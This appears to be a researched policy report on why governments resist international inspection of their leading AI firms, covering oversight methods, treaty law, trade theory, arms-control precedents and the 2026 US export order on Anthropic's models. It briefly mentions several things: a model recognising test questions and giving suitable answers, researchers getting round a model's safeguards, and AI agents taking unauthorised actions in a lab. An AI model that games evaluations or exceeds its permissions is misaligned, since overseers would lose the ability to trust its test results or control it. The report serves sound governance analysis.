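# Why states resist international oversight of their national AI champions

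## How an international body could oversee AI companies

A small number of companies build the most capable AI models, which the industry calls frontier models. Most are American or Chinese, and each answers mainly to its home government, but their models could also harm people in other countries. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, told a Security Council meeting in September 2026 that no country can contain the risks alone, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Such arguments motivate proposals for international oversight, meaning inspection, testing, auditing or rule enforcement by a body that does not answer only to the firm's home government.

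Many governments support international oversight of AI companies in principle, but their support tends to weaken when inspectors would be visiting their own firms, partly because of what those firms have come to mean to the state.

### National champions and AI champions

A national champion is a firm, usually private, that its government favours and protects because it serves national economic or security aims. An AI champion is one that develops advanced AI models. The practice is much older than AI. The British government backed the merger of four companies into Imperial Chemical Industries in 1926, and French governments ran much of their industrial policy this way after 1945. Airbus and Huawei are current examples.

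Governments rarely name national AI champions formally. China came close to an official list in 2018, when it designated Baidu, Alibaba, iFlytek, Tencent and SenseTime as AI champions. In *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, Frazier (2025) also counts companies that no government has singled out but that benefit from governments' general wish to see them grow.

Money is the most obvious help that states give their AI companies. Frazier writes that the Chinese government has put large sums directly into AI and given developers preferential access to computing power. Diplomatic backing can matter as much. When France hosted an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025, its officials used much of the event to promote the French developer Mistral, and President Macron courted investors by promising to "simplify" EU regulation.

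Export policy protects a champion by holding back its foreign rivals. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips abroad, and Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has asked Washington to tighten those limits. Government contracts tie the state and the company together even more closely. Once a ministry or an army relies on a company's models, the company's systems contain government secrets, so the government has its own reasons to care who else can inspect them.

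### What an overseer could ask for

An international body with oversight powers could make requests of AI companies that vary in intrusiveness. The least intrusive would be for incident reports and safety documents, followed by access to the model and records of computing use, and then entry into data centres. More intrusive requests would tell the body more, but they would also expose more of what the company or its government wants to keep private.

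An incident report describes something that went wrong, or nearly did. At the Security Council meeting, Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting mechanism, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for fast and accurate reporting systems. Such reports reveal fairly little beyond an embarrassing failure and perhaps the existence of an unreleased model, unless they include technical detail. An account of how someone got round a safeguard also shows others how to do it until the company fixes the fault. Altman's request included secure channels for sharing vulnerabilities, which would reduce some of that risk.

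Safety documents set out how a company tests its models, who can stop a release and what happens when a test goes badly. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) rates information about a company's structure as low in sensitivity, because much of it is public or nearly so and disclosing the rest would mainly put the company's reputation at risk. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, says the easiest check is whether companies have published the documents they promised to publish. More detailed documents would reveal more sensitive information. Belfield imagines companies having to argue, before they train a large model, that the training will be acceptably safe. That argument would cover the model's expected abilities, which would interest competitors, and the security around it, which would interest thieves.

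The most basic form of access to a model lets the tester send questions and read the answers, as a customer would. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats this as the minimum, with generous limits on the number of questions. The company loses almost nothing by granting it for a model already on sale, but granting it before release shows outsiders what the company's next product can do.

Stronger assurance may require access to the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it runs), permission to retrain it, or access to its weights. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them and has enough hardware can run the model without the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that deeper access could expose commercial property and assets critical to national security to leaks, theft or sabotage. One remedy it takes from corporate mergers is the clean room, an isolated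 environment where a separate team examines confidential material.

Even with good access, an overseer can test only the model that the company hands over. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the overseer's task into confirming that the declared uses of large-scale computing follow the rules and confirming that there are no undeclared ones. Tests of public products miss whatever a developer runs privately. A dishonest developer might also recognise the testers' questions and arrange for the model to give suitable answers. To find an undeclared model, the overseer has to look at the computing power that produced it.

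Computing records show which chips were running, when, and for how long. The activity that Baker and colleagues want to monitor uses thousands of specialised chips over several months, so it should show up in any honest records. From the same records, a competitor could estimate roughly how large the company's next model is and when to expect it. If an army or intelligence agency rents some of the chips, the records may also reveal something about that use.

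Belfield describes a less intrusive scheme, in which the auditor sends a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to reply in time may be busy with an unreported training run, but the auditor learns nothing about the content of the work.

The last measure is to let inspectors into data centres, where they could count the chips, look for signs of tampering and compare what they find with the records. Almost everything a developer wants to protect is on the site or passes through it, and Baker and colleagues list model weights, algorithms, training data and user data among the sensitive material. Inspectors may also see how the building is guarded and who else uses it. Belfield would therefore limit visits to the largest clusters, and perhaps to a random selection of chips or racks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends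 building AI data centres away from sensitive military installations, so that inspectors are less likely to see something sensitive by accident.

The order of the ladder is only approximate. A guided walk past a few racks reveals much less than a copy of the weights, and the chip challenge may reveal less than a thorough safety document. How much each measure reveals depends on who sees the material and whether they can take it with them.

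### One test, two routes

Under direct oversight, the international body deals with the firm itself by demanding documents, entering premises or imposing penalties. Under oversight through states, it binds or audits governments, and each government regulates the firms in its territory. Baker and colleagues allow for both arrangements, since the party that has to prove its compliance in their scheme can be a private institution or a government that constrains the companies under its jurisdiction.

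An international body might want to know, before a company releases a model, whether the model would help an amateur make a biological weapon.

Under direct oversight, the body orders the company in writing to provide access by a certain date. The body's own staff ask the questions, decide whether to investigate further and write the verdict. If the company refuses, the body can penalise it. The home government may approve or object, but the procedure does not depend on its help.

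Under oversight through states, the international body contacts the government instead of contacting the company directly. The government must have its own testing system, such as one of the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States, Japan and others had agreed by 2024 to link in a network. The national institute tests the model, and the international body then checks whether the questions were hard enough, whether the testers had enough access, and what the government did about any bad result. If the work was poor, the body criticizes the government, not the company.

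In that case, the company needs to share its secrets only with its own government, which may already know many of them. But the international body has to judge a test it did not run, using evidence from a government that may want the model released.

What an international body asks of AI companies is a separate question from whether it deals with them directly or through their governments. A company could send incident reports straight to an international office or to a ministry that passes them on, and inspectors could enter a data centre on their own authority or at the state's invitation. Belfield compares an agency that monitors firms and facilities with one that certifies whole jurisdictions, and regards the difference as a matter of degree.

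### Why treaties bind states by default

International law tends to favour oversight through states. Article 26 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) provides that a treaty in force is "binding upon the parties to it", and the parties to an arms control or safety treaty are normally states rather than companies. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, said in a 1928 case about the courts of Danzig that a treaty does not by itself give private people rights or duties, but that states may intend one to contain rules of this kind, which national courts then enforce.

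A treaty duty normally reaches a company in two steps, from the treaty to the government and from the government to the firm. *International Law in the Boardroom* (Parella, 2023) calls this the "state pathway". *The Imposition of International Obligations on Domestic Non-State Actors* (Matos, 2026) explains that if the second step fails, the state is liable under international law and the company is not. Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars a state from using its internal law to justify a failure to perform a treaty, so a country that promised to test frontier models would still be in breach if its parliament never passed the necessary statute.

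States can depart from this default. International criminal law applies directly to individuals, and some of the laws of war apply directly to rebel groups. For companies, *corporate responsibility in public international law* cites the rules on deep-seabed mining in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Matos argues that states have a general capacity to impose international duties on private persons and companies, even without a link of nationality or territory, provided they respect the sovereignty of other states. That condition is a serious one for AI because a frontier developer has its offices and data centres inside some state's territory, whereas seabed miners work beyond any country's jurisdiction.

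Vázquez (2005) argues in *Direct vs. Indirect Obligations of Corporations Under International Law* that the obstacle to applying international rules directly to companies is more political than conceptual. States would lose control over compliance if the rules were effectively enforced, and companies would probably ignore them otherwise. A government that regulates its own firms under a treaty can interpret the text generously, take its time, or break the treaty and accept the consequences. It has less freedom to do these things once another body can give the firms orders.

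Vázquez wrote after an attempt to impose international obligations directly on companies had failed. In August 2003, a UN sub-commission approved a set of human rights norms addressed to corporations. Business groups objected that the norms shifted responsibility from governments to companies, and in April 2004 the UN Commission on Human Rights declined to adopt them.

An international body therefore needs the cooperation of a government or the company itself to gain direct power over an AI developer. The home state can consent to this in a treaty and, where its constitution requires, pass a domestic law that makes the firm obey. Foreign governments can also set legal conditions for companies that want to sell in their markets. Or the company can volunteer. Parella found American corporations complying with international law even when the pathway through the state had broken down, so voluntary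 cooperation is possible, but a company that lets testers in voluntarily can later refuse them access.

### The position in late 2026

No international body can compel a frontier developer to open its models. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes their job as assessing evidence and building agreement between countries. China is promoting a World AI Cooperation Organization. The European Commission comes closest to being an outside inspector, since it can use the EU's AI Act against foreign developers that sell models in the bloc. The EU's member states gave this supranational regulator authority over their common market, and the United States and China have no vote in how it uses that authority.

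On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the Commission, called for mandatory testing before release, with enough access for outside experts to judge the risks. They also asked UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards and verify compliance. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. The countries that did not sign therefore include the home countries of OpenAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

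Two months later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year and to establish independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue these goals.

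## Why governments protect strategically important firms from outside inspection

A government that keeps foreign inspectors away from its AI champion may want to protect the firm's profits, its own military secrets, its authority over the industry, or a supplier it cannot easily replace. Most refusals probably involve more than one of these motives. Separating them is still useful because a concession that would reassure a government worried about spies does little for one worried about market share.

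### Profit and market share

In an ordinary competitive market, competition keeps profits low, so a government gains little when its own firm makes a sale instead of a foreign one. When a few firms dominate a world market, profits stay high, and a government can raise national income by helping its own firm take business from a foreign rival. Economists call this strategic trade policy, where "strategic" refers to how the firms react to each other, not to weapons. Spencer and Brander's *Strategic trade policy* (2008) summarises the theory, including their 1985 model of two firms that export to a third country.

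In that model, each firm chooses how much to sell, taking the other's output as given. A subsidy lowers the home firm's costs, so it sells more. The price falls, the foreign firm cuts back, and the home firm's profit rises by more than the subsidy costs taxpayers. An oversight requirement that raises the home firm's costs has the opposite effect.

In this hypothetical example, two firms sell the same product at a price equal to 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs 10 to make. An international body may inspect firm A alone or both firms, and compliance adds 6 to an inspected firm's cost per unit.

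| | Output of A and B | Price | Profit of A | Profit of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No oversight | 30 and 30 | 40 | 900 | 900 |
| Oversight of A only | 26 and 32 | 42 | 676 | 1,024 |
| Oversight of both | 28 and 28 | 44 | 784 | 784 |

When the body inspects only firm A, A loses 224. Compliance accounts for 156 of that (26 units at 6 each), and the other 68 comes from sales lost to B, even after the price rise. When both firms bear the cost, each loses 116, about half as much, because neither takes sales from the other and customers pay part of the cost. A government that cares about profit should therefore resist one-sided oversight much more strongly than reciprocal oversight.

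Even when oversight is reciprocal, both countries lose profit, so their governments have a reason to accept it only if they also value the safety it brings. Suppose each country values the inspection of each firm at 100, wherever the firm is, because an accident could cross borders. If both firms are inspected, each country gets 784 in profit and 200 in safety, or 984 in total, which is more than the 900 it gets with no inspections. But if only one country accepts inspection, it gets 776 and the other gets 1,124. Each country does better by refusing, whatever the other does, so both refuse and get 900.

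Spencer and Brander describe the same prisoner's dilemma in export subsidies. They note that a government tends to see ending its own subsidies as a concession, but may agree to end them if other countries do the same.

A government has more to lose if the market has room for only one firm. In Spencer and Brander's aircraft example, either Boeing or Airbus would earn 50 if it entered alone, but each would lose 5 if both entered. A European subsidy of 6 makes entry worthwhile for Airbus whatever Boeing does, so Boeing stays out. Several companies currently compete at the frontier of AI, but a government that expects a single winner could see even a small inspection cost as a threat to its whole AI industry.

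The theory depends heavily on how the firms compete. Spencer and Brander cite a 1986 result by Eaton and Grossman that if firms set prices instead of quantities, the best policy is typically to tax exports, not subsidise them. In such a market, if an inspected firm raised its price, its rival would probably raise its price too, which would reduce the inspected firm's loss. Much of the cost of testing an AI model is also fixed regardless of how many people later use the model, and a fixed fee would leave both firms in the table selling 30 units. Delay is more damaging, because a rival can win customers while the inspected firm waits for the result.

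A government that resists inspection mainly for profit should be willing to bargain. It will ask for short deadlines, cheap tests and the same rules for foreign competitors, and its resistance should weaken as it gets them.

### Military secrets and the fear of falling behind

An inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may also harm the inspected state by revealing secrets that matter in a conflict. Coe and Vaynman (2019) call this the transparency–security trade-off in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*.

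Their model has two states. One could arm in secret, and the other could respond by arming or attacking. An agreement would save both of them the expense, but it has to meet two conditions. Monitoring must be good enough that cheating does not pay. The required level rises if the state could arm quickly or if the new weapons would change the balance of power. Monitoring must also not reveal so much that the inspecting state would do better to exploit the information than to keep the agreement. If τ is the chance that monitoring detects a violation, a deal that relies on inspections is possible only when

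τ needed to prove compliance ≤ τ the inspected state can safely bear.

Suppose the inspecting state needs a 70% chance of detecting a violation, but inspections with more than a 50% chance would leave the other state dangerously exposed. No arrangement then satisfies both. If a new procedure hides unrelated secrets and raises the safe limit to 80%, a deal becomes possible even if the two states trust each other no more than before.

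Distrust alone does not prevent agreement in this model. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, it could allow enough inspection that the other side would almost certainly notice cheating, and both would be better off. States also do not need inspections when they can see enough from outside. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited battleships without inspectors because no country could hide a battleship under construction. AI is harder to monitor from outside because a satellite can find a large data centre but cannot show what the chips inside are computing.

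Coe and Vaynman test the model on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War, which together account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. Iraq is the clearest example of a state that feared espionage by inspectors. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct visits, almost always to sites connected with the security of Saddam Hussein's regime. Saddam's fear had some basis, since the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was supporting efforts to overthrow him.

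States may also want to hide weakness. Between the wars, Britain opposed inspections partly because they would reveal how low its military stocks had fallen, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". An AI developer with poor security would have a similar reason to keep inspectors out.

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compare 24 military technologies to explain why some are easier to inspect than others. They ask how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and how deeply the technology is built into the rest of the economy and the armed forces. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but the technology is isolated, so states could accept intrusive inspections that revealed little about their other forces. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into what they call the "dead zone", where inspectors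 must look closely to detect a violation and will also see a great deal unrelated to it.

That forecast is about controls on military AI, and some forms of oversight are less demanding for inspectors. A rule that every very large model must pass a safety test applies to military and civilian models alike, so inspectors do not have to tell them apart. New verification tools might also confirm what a data centre's chips are doing without exposing the work. Exposure remains a problem, however, if the same data centre serves an intelligence agency.

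Governments also fear falling behind a rival that cheats. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that American institutions would enforce an AI treaty at home while China's leaders ignored it, and that China wants limits partly because it is behind in models and hardware. A government that fears cheating has reason to want more inspection of its rival, but if it also fears espionage, it has reason to want less inspection at home. It is unlikely to get an inspectorate that is intrusive abroad and lenient at home.

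Dodge and Hochberg argue that proprietary models make effective verification impossible. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, is less pessimistic and points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. He thinks leaders are unlikely to accept the equivalent for AI today, but might if they came to believe the alternative was a race to catastrophe. The treaties suggest that distrust need not prevent inspection, but they are a less encouraging precedent for AI as a technology because, by Vaynman and Volpe's reasoning, nuclear weapons are much easier to isolate from everything else a state wants to hide.

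States may also refuse inspection to keep an advantage, even when they have no secrets at stake. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) lists advantage among the aims of negotiation, alongside disarmament and stability. Calls for openness can be just as self-interested. According to War on the Rocks, President Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal for aerial inspection promised the United States a large intelligence gain when Soviet security depended on hiding relative weakness.

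Coe and Vaynman reply that even a state that wants superiority should want it as cheaply as possible, so this desire does not by itself rule out a deal. That reply is less convincing for AI than for missiles, because a limit on missiles saves money, while advanced AI earns money for the country that sells it.

If a government's real concern is secrets, it can be expected to object to the inspection of particular rooms, customers or kinds of data, or to inspectors of particular nationalities, and to show much less interest in the rest of the proposal. Iraq's obstruction fits this pattern well.

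### Who has the final say

Even an inspection that cost nothing and leaked no secrets could deprive a government of final authority over an industry it considers vital. Scholars of international relations call such losses sovereignty costs. They are small when governments only exchange advice, larger when a treaty binds them, and usually largest when an independent body interprets the rules, because a government cannot foresee everything that body will decide. This is one reason states often choose vague or non-binding commitments and rarely delegate real decisions to international bodies except within narrow limits.

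*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) defines its subject as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI technologies. It draws a comparison with air power, where a country that relies on foreign aircraft or airfields can lose access to them in a crisis. It proposes measuring sovereignty by the share of a country's computing power and frontier models that comes from domestic sources. Outside inspection does not lower that share, because the chips and models stay where they are. But a government that owns every chip may still have to wait for a foreign body's permission to use a new model, and the measure does not capture that loss of control.

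Governments have already resisted sharing authority over military uses of AI. In early 2026 the Pentagon clashed with Anthropic, which would not allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* interprets the dispute as a contest over who sets the limits on military use. A government that will not let its own supplier set those limits is unlikely to let an international committee do so.

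Sovereignty alone is a weak explanation, because states give up authority when they get enough in return. Euro-area governments, for example, handed supervision of their largest banks to the European Central Bank. A state that consents to a treaty is also exercising its sovereignty, and it can often withdraw later. The traditional rule against outside interference protects a country's internal affairs, but an AI model that could help someone attack another country is not purely an internal matter. Officials sometimes invoke sovereignty to end an argument without saying which decision they are afraid of losing control over.

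The clearest evidence is a government that is willing to share information but not to accept orders. It may offer to have its own agency run the same tests and publish the results, yet reject any provision that lets an outside body block a release. It would hold that position even if the inspectors came from an ally and every rival accepted the same rule.

### Lobbying and dependence

A firm helps to decide what its government regards as the national interest. The explanations so far leave this out because they treat the government as a single actor pursuing that interest. Spencer and Brander acknowledge that trade policy may reward groups that give large donations to the government, whether or not the country gains. The burden of AI oversight would fall on a few rich companies with strong reasons to fight it, while the benefits would be spread thinly over billions of people, most of whom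 cannot vote in those companies' home countries.

Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against international restraint much as they now lobby against domestic regulation. He adds that their leaders tend to believe in the benefits of advanced AI and expect large personal rewards from building it, so their opposition may be sincere. He also expects restraint to become less popular as people come to rely on AI at work and at home.

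A government that depends on a company's products can protect the company without being lobbied. If an army plans operations with a particular model, an order to suspend the model harms the army as well as the developer. According to the Cairo Review, the leading American developers will become more like defence contractors, an arrangement it sums up as "private ownership, public dependence". Arms makers have long had some protection of this kind, as when Britain halted a bribery investigation of BAE Systems.

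But AI companies also depend on the government. The Cairo Review notes that they need its help with chips, electricity, permits and foreign markets, so a government that wants to inspect them has plenty of leverage. It also has a good reason to inspect, since a faulty model would put its own operations at risk.

Companies do not always lobby against oversight. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, has suggested an international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could include China. A company may prefer such a body to rules that its competitors can escape.

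Coe and Vaynman doubt that domestic politics explains much by itself. They argue that hardliners can block arms agreements mainly because the inspections that would satisfy them are too intrusive for the other side to accept. Domestic upheaval, such as leadership changes and social unrest, sometimes makes agreements possible, according to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026).

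If domestic politics is the main reason a government resists inspection, its position should change more with elections, contracts and appointments than with the design of the inspection. The department that buys from the company may also oppose inspection while the department that regulates the company is more open to it. If the government changes its position shortly after the company does, the company has probably influenced it.

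### How to recognise a pretext

Security is a convenient public reason for refusing outside inspection. Officials can decline to explain it because the details are secret, whereas openly defending one company's profits may offend trading partners. Security and commercial interests are also hard to separate in AI, where a company's model weights can be both a trade secret and a military asset.

Negotiators can test a government's objection to inspection by changing the offer and seeing whether the objection weakens. They can protect secrets through managed access, which is inspection under agreed limits such as covered equipment, escorted routes or restricted sampling. They can also bind the company's foreign rivals to the same rules.

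In the 1980s negotiations over intermediate-range nuclear missiles, the United States first proposed inspections at any time and in any place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept their own proposal either, because it would expose their weapons plants to Soviet spies. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the Americans proposed access to only one production facility, with a sensor that could detect a banned missile without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

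American objections eased once the procedure protected the secrets, which suggests that the concern was real. Coe and Vaynman report that Soviet political leaders decided their military was resisting inspection largely to hide its own waste and incompetence. The leaders overruled the military's security objection, and both governments accepted the treaty in 1987.

For AI, negotiators would learn more by offering the two changes separately. Limits on what inspectors can see protect both commercial and military secrets, and rules that bind rivals ease fears about both market share and national power. If a government accepts the two changes together, that shows the package was sufficient, but not which motive was stronger. If it still refuses, negotiators could let its own agency run the tests and make the final decision. Acceptance would then suggest that it had objected to outside authority,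 while another refusal would suggest that the reason was the company's influence or the government's dependence on it.

A government that keeps refusing inspection may not believe that the protections will work, so its refusal does not prove that its objections are a pretext. Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction as evidence that it was hiding weapons, although some intelligence analysts suggested that the regime might also be worried about its own safety. Investigators found after the 2003 invasion that Iraq had no banned weapons to hide, which fits the analysts' explanation.

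## The United States: rejection of international AI bodies and control of access to models

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are all American companies, so an international inspectorate for frontier AI could do little without the US government's consent. The Trump administration has rejected international governance of AI in increasingly blunt terms since early 2025, but it has imposed its own controls on the companies. In June 2026 it barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, and the order also took both offline for American customers.

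### What American officials have said

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned against paralysing AI with regulation, and the United States declined to sign an international statement on the technology (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). Britain did not sign either. The statement would not have created any inspectors, so the US refusal is weak evidence that it opposes inspection.

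At the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI" (Arms Control Association, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). He gave his reasons in the same speech, transcribed in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). He argued that a good future with AI depended partly on "the independence and sovereignty of nations", and he called existential risk an ideological fixation. He also wanted American AI to become a "global gold standard", which other countries would buy in complete packages. He repeated the rejection at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

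In June 2026 the administration offered other countries an alternative, the Declaration on AI Opportunity. It presented the declaration at a Washington meeting of Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on technology supply chains. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, told the meeting that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau attacked "the myth of AI global governance" at the UN and at the world AI organisation that China is promoting, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean counts 35 economies that signed and reports criticism that the initiative is non-binding.

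On 1 September 2026, as the United States opened a G20 meeting in North Carolina, a White House official went further, saying the administration would press members not to create any new institutions for governing AI. Washington could simply stay out of a new institution, but Stan suggests it would still have reason to object because national governments cite the G20's agreed language when they regulate at home, even though the G20 cannot compel them to act. American companies sell in those countries, and the administration has already threatened trade action over EU enforcement against them.

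President Trump took the same position at the UN General Assembly on 22 September, the day 21 countries called for mandatory testing. He rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI and said he would not stifle its growth, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said "we oppose any form of globalist regulation". Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) also quotes him as saying that AI had "some bad elements" that needed very careful management. He evidently accepts that AI needs monitoring but wants the United States to do it.

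G20 leaders are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026) lists "super intelligence", the administration's preferred name for AI, among the themes. The leaders' communiqué will be the first test of whether the September request succeeded.

Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, describes the administration and its allies as isolated in wanting AI to accelerate without government ground rules. This probably overstates their isolation on international bodies. Britain and France also did not join the September call for mandatory testing, and they may find it convenient that the United States objects so they don't have to.

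### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June 2026. The public could use Fable 5, which blocked dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of approved partners could use it, for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

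On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

Lawyers call this kind of document an "is informed" letter. Export rules normally include a public list of the goods and technologies that need a licence, but an "is informed" letter lets the Commerce Department tell one company privately that a particular export now needs one. According to Just Security, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

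Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when an export might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. That regulation does not easily justify a rule that also covered Canadians and Norwegians, and Mayer Brown calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

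The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology or source code, was not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access. Lutnick assumed in his letter that it already had that power. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

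The order applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that it took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Checking each user's nationality would not have been enough either. Businesses had built the models into software tools and automated agents, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that a foreign employee could reach a restricted model indirectly through them. Mythos 5 had few users, all of them approved, but American organisations, including Anthropic, also employ foreigners. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that evening.

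| Date in 2026 | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Open to selected partners | Open to the public |
| 12 June | Licence required for all foreigners; offline for everyone | Licence required for all foreigners; offline for everyone |
| 26 June | No licence required for listed organisations, their foreign employees or Anthropic's own | No change |
| 30 June | Licence requirement withdrawn | Licence requirement withdrawn; public access returned on 1 July |

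The listed organisations were all American, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

Before Lutnick withdrew the order, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, to report malicious activity to the government, and to cooperate on protocols for these models and future ones. Lutnick said he could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic also offered government testers computing power for their research and earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security.

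The administration and Anthropic still disagree about how dangerous the original fault was. The administration says Amazon raised a serious concern and Anthropic failed to take it seriously. Anthropic says several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. If so, keeping foreigners from using Fable 5 denied them very little. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying this, but it also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and the government accepted the result.

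Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a congressional committee in July that the decision had not gone through interagency review and that the law did not require it to, according to S&P Global (2026). Helberg gave his speech opposing a restrictive approach to AI on 25 June, while the order was still in force.

Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after they disagreed over military uses of Anthropic's models. The Pentagon had never before given that label to an American company. A government may therefore coerce its own AI champion while shielding the industry from foreign regulators.

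### Why a foreign inspector would need an American licence

Under the deemed-export rule in American law, showing technology to a foreigner can count as exporting it, even if nothing leaves the country. The regulation, quoted in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, treats releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Foreign persons include organisations incorporated outside the United States, but not American citizens or lawful permanent residents.

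If an employee of a California chip design company shows controlled design files to a French colleague on a temporary visa, US law treats this as sending the files to France. The company needs a licence to show her the files if it would need one to ship them there.

Chatting with an AI model is probably not a release of technology in this sense. Harvard Law Review points out that a Fable user receives answers but never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. The government's best reply is probably that users can distill the model by training a new one on its answers to a huge number of questions. But engineers can also, with effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, and the deemed-export rule expressly excludes that version. Since Lutnick withdrew the order after 18 days, the courts may never decide the question.

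While the order stood, however, a foreign inspector would have needed an American licence to test either model, even if she came from an allied country or worked in Anthropic's own offices. This is an inference from the order's wording, which covered every foreign person and made no exception for safety testing. An international inspectorate would normally count as a foreign person itself. An American on its staff could have used the models, but would have needed a licence to give her foreign colleagues access.

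The government would have a better legal case for applying the rule to deeper inspection. The stronger forms of testing require inspectors to examine or retrain a model, which involves access to its weights. According to Harvard Law Review, such access is probably a release of technology.

The United States could admit inspectors under a licence requirement by agreeing in a treaty to license them in advance. Lutnick's letter of 26 June, which exempted named organisations and their foreign staff, is a rough model for this. But an inspectorate admitted on the same terms would be in a weak position, because the government whose companies it was inspecting could remove it from the list at any time.

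Oversight through states would avoid most of this difficulty, because staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, could examine the model. The government would still have to decide how much technical detail to send abroad, and a cautious official could remove the details an outsider would need to judge the test.

### Foreign testing by agreement

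The United States has allowed a foreign government to carry out serious technical tests of American models, with the developers' permission. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its release, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The institute had already evaluated a preview of Mythos in April. The preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

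The June order made no exception for the British institute's foreign staff, and Chatham House counts non-American safety institutes among those whose access the clampdown restricted. It is less clear whether the order interrupted a test. The institute had worked on Fable 5 before the release, when no order existed, and by August it was reporting unauthorised actions by Anthropic's agents in its laboratory. If the order did interrupt the institute's work, the gap was probably short. Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, but the order ended that offer days later.

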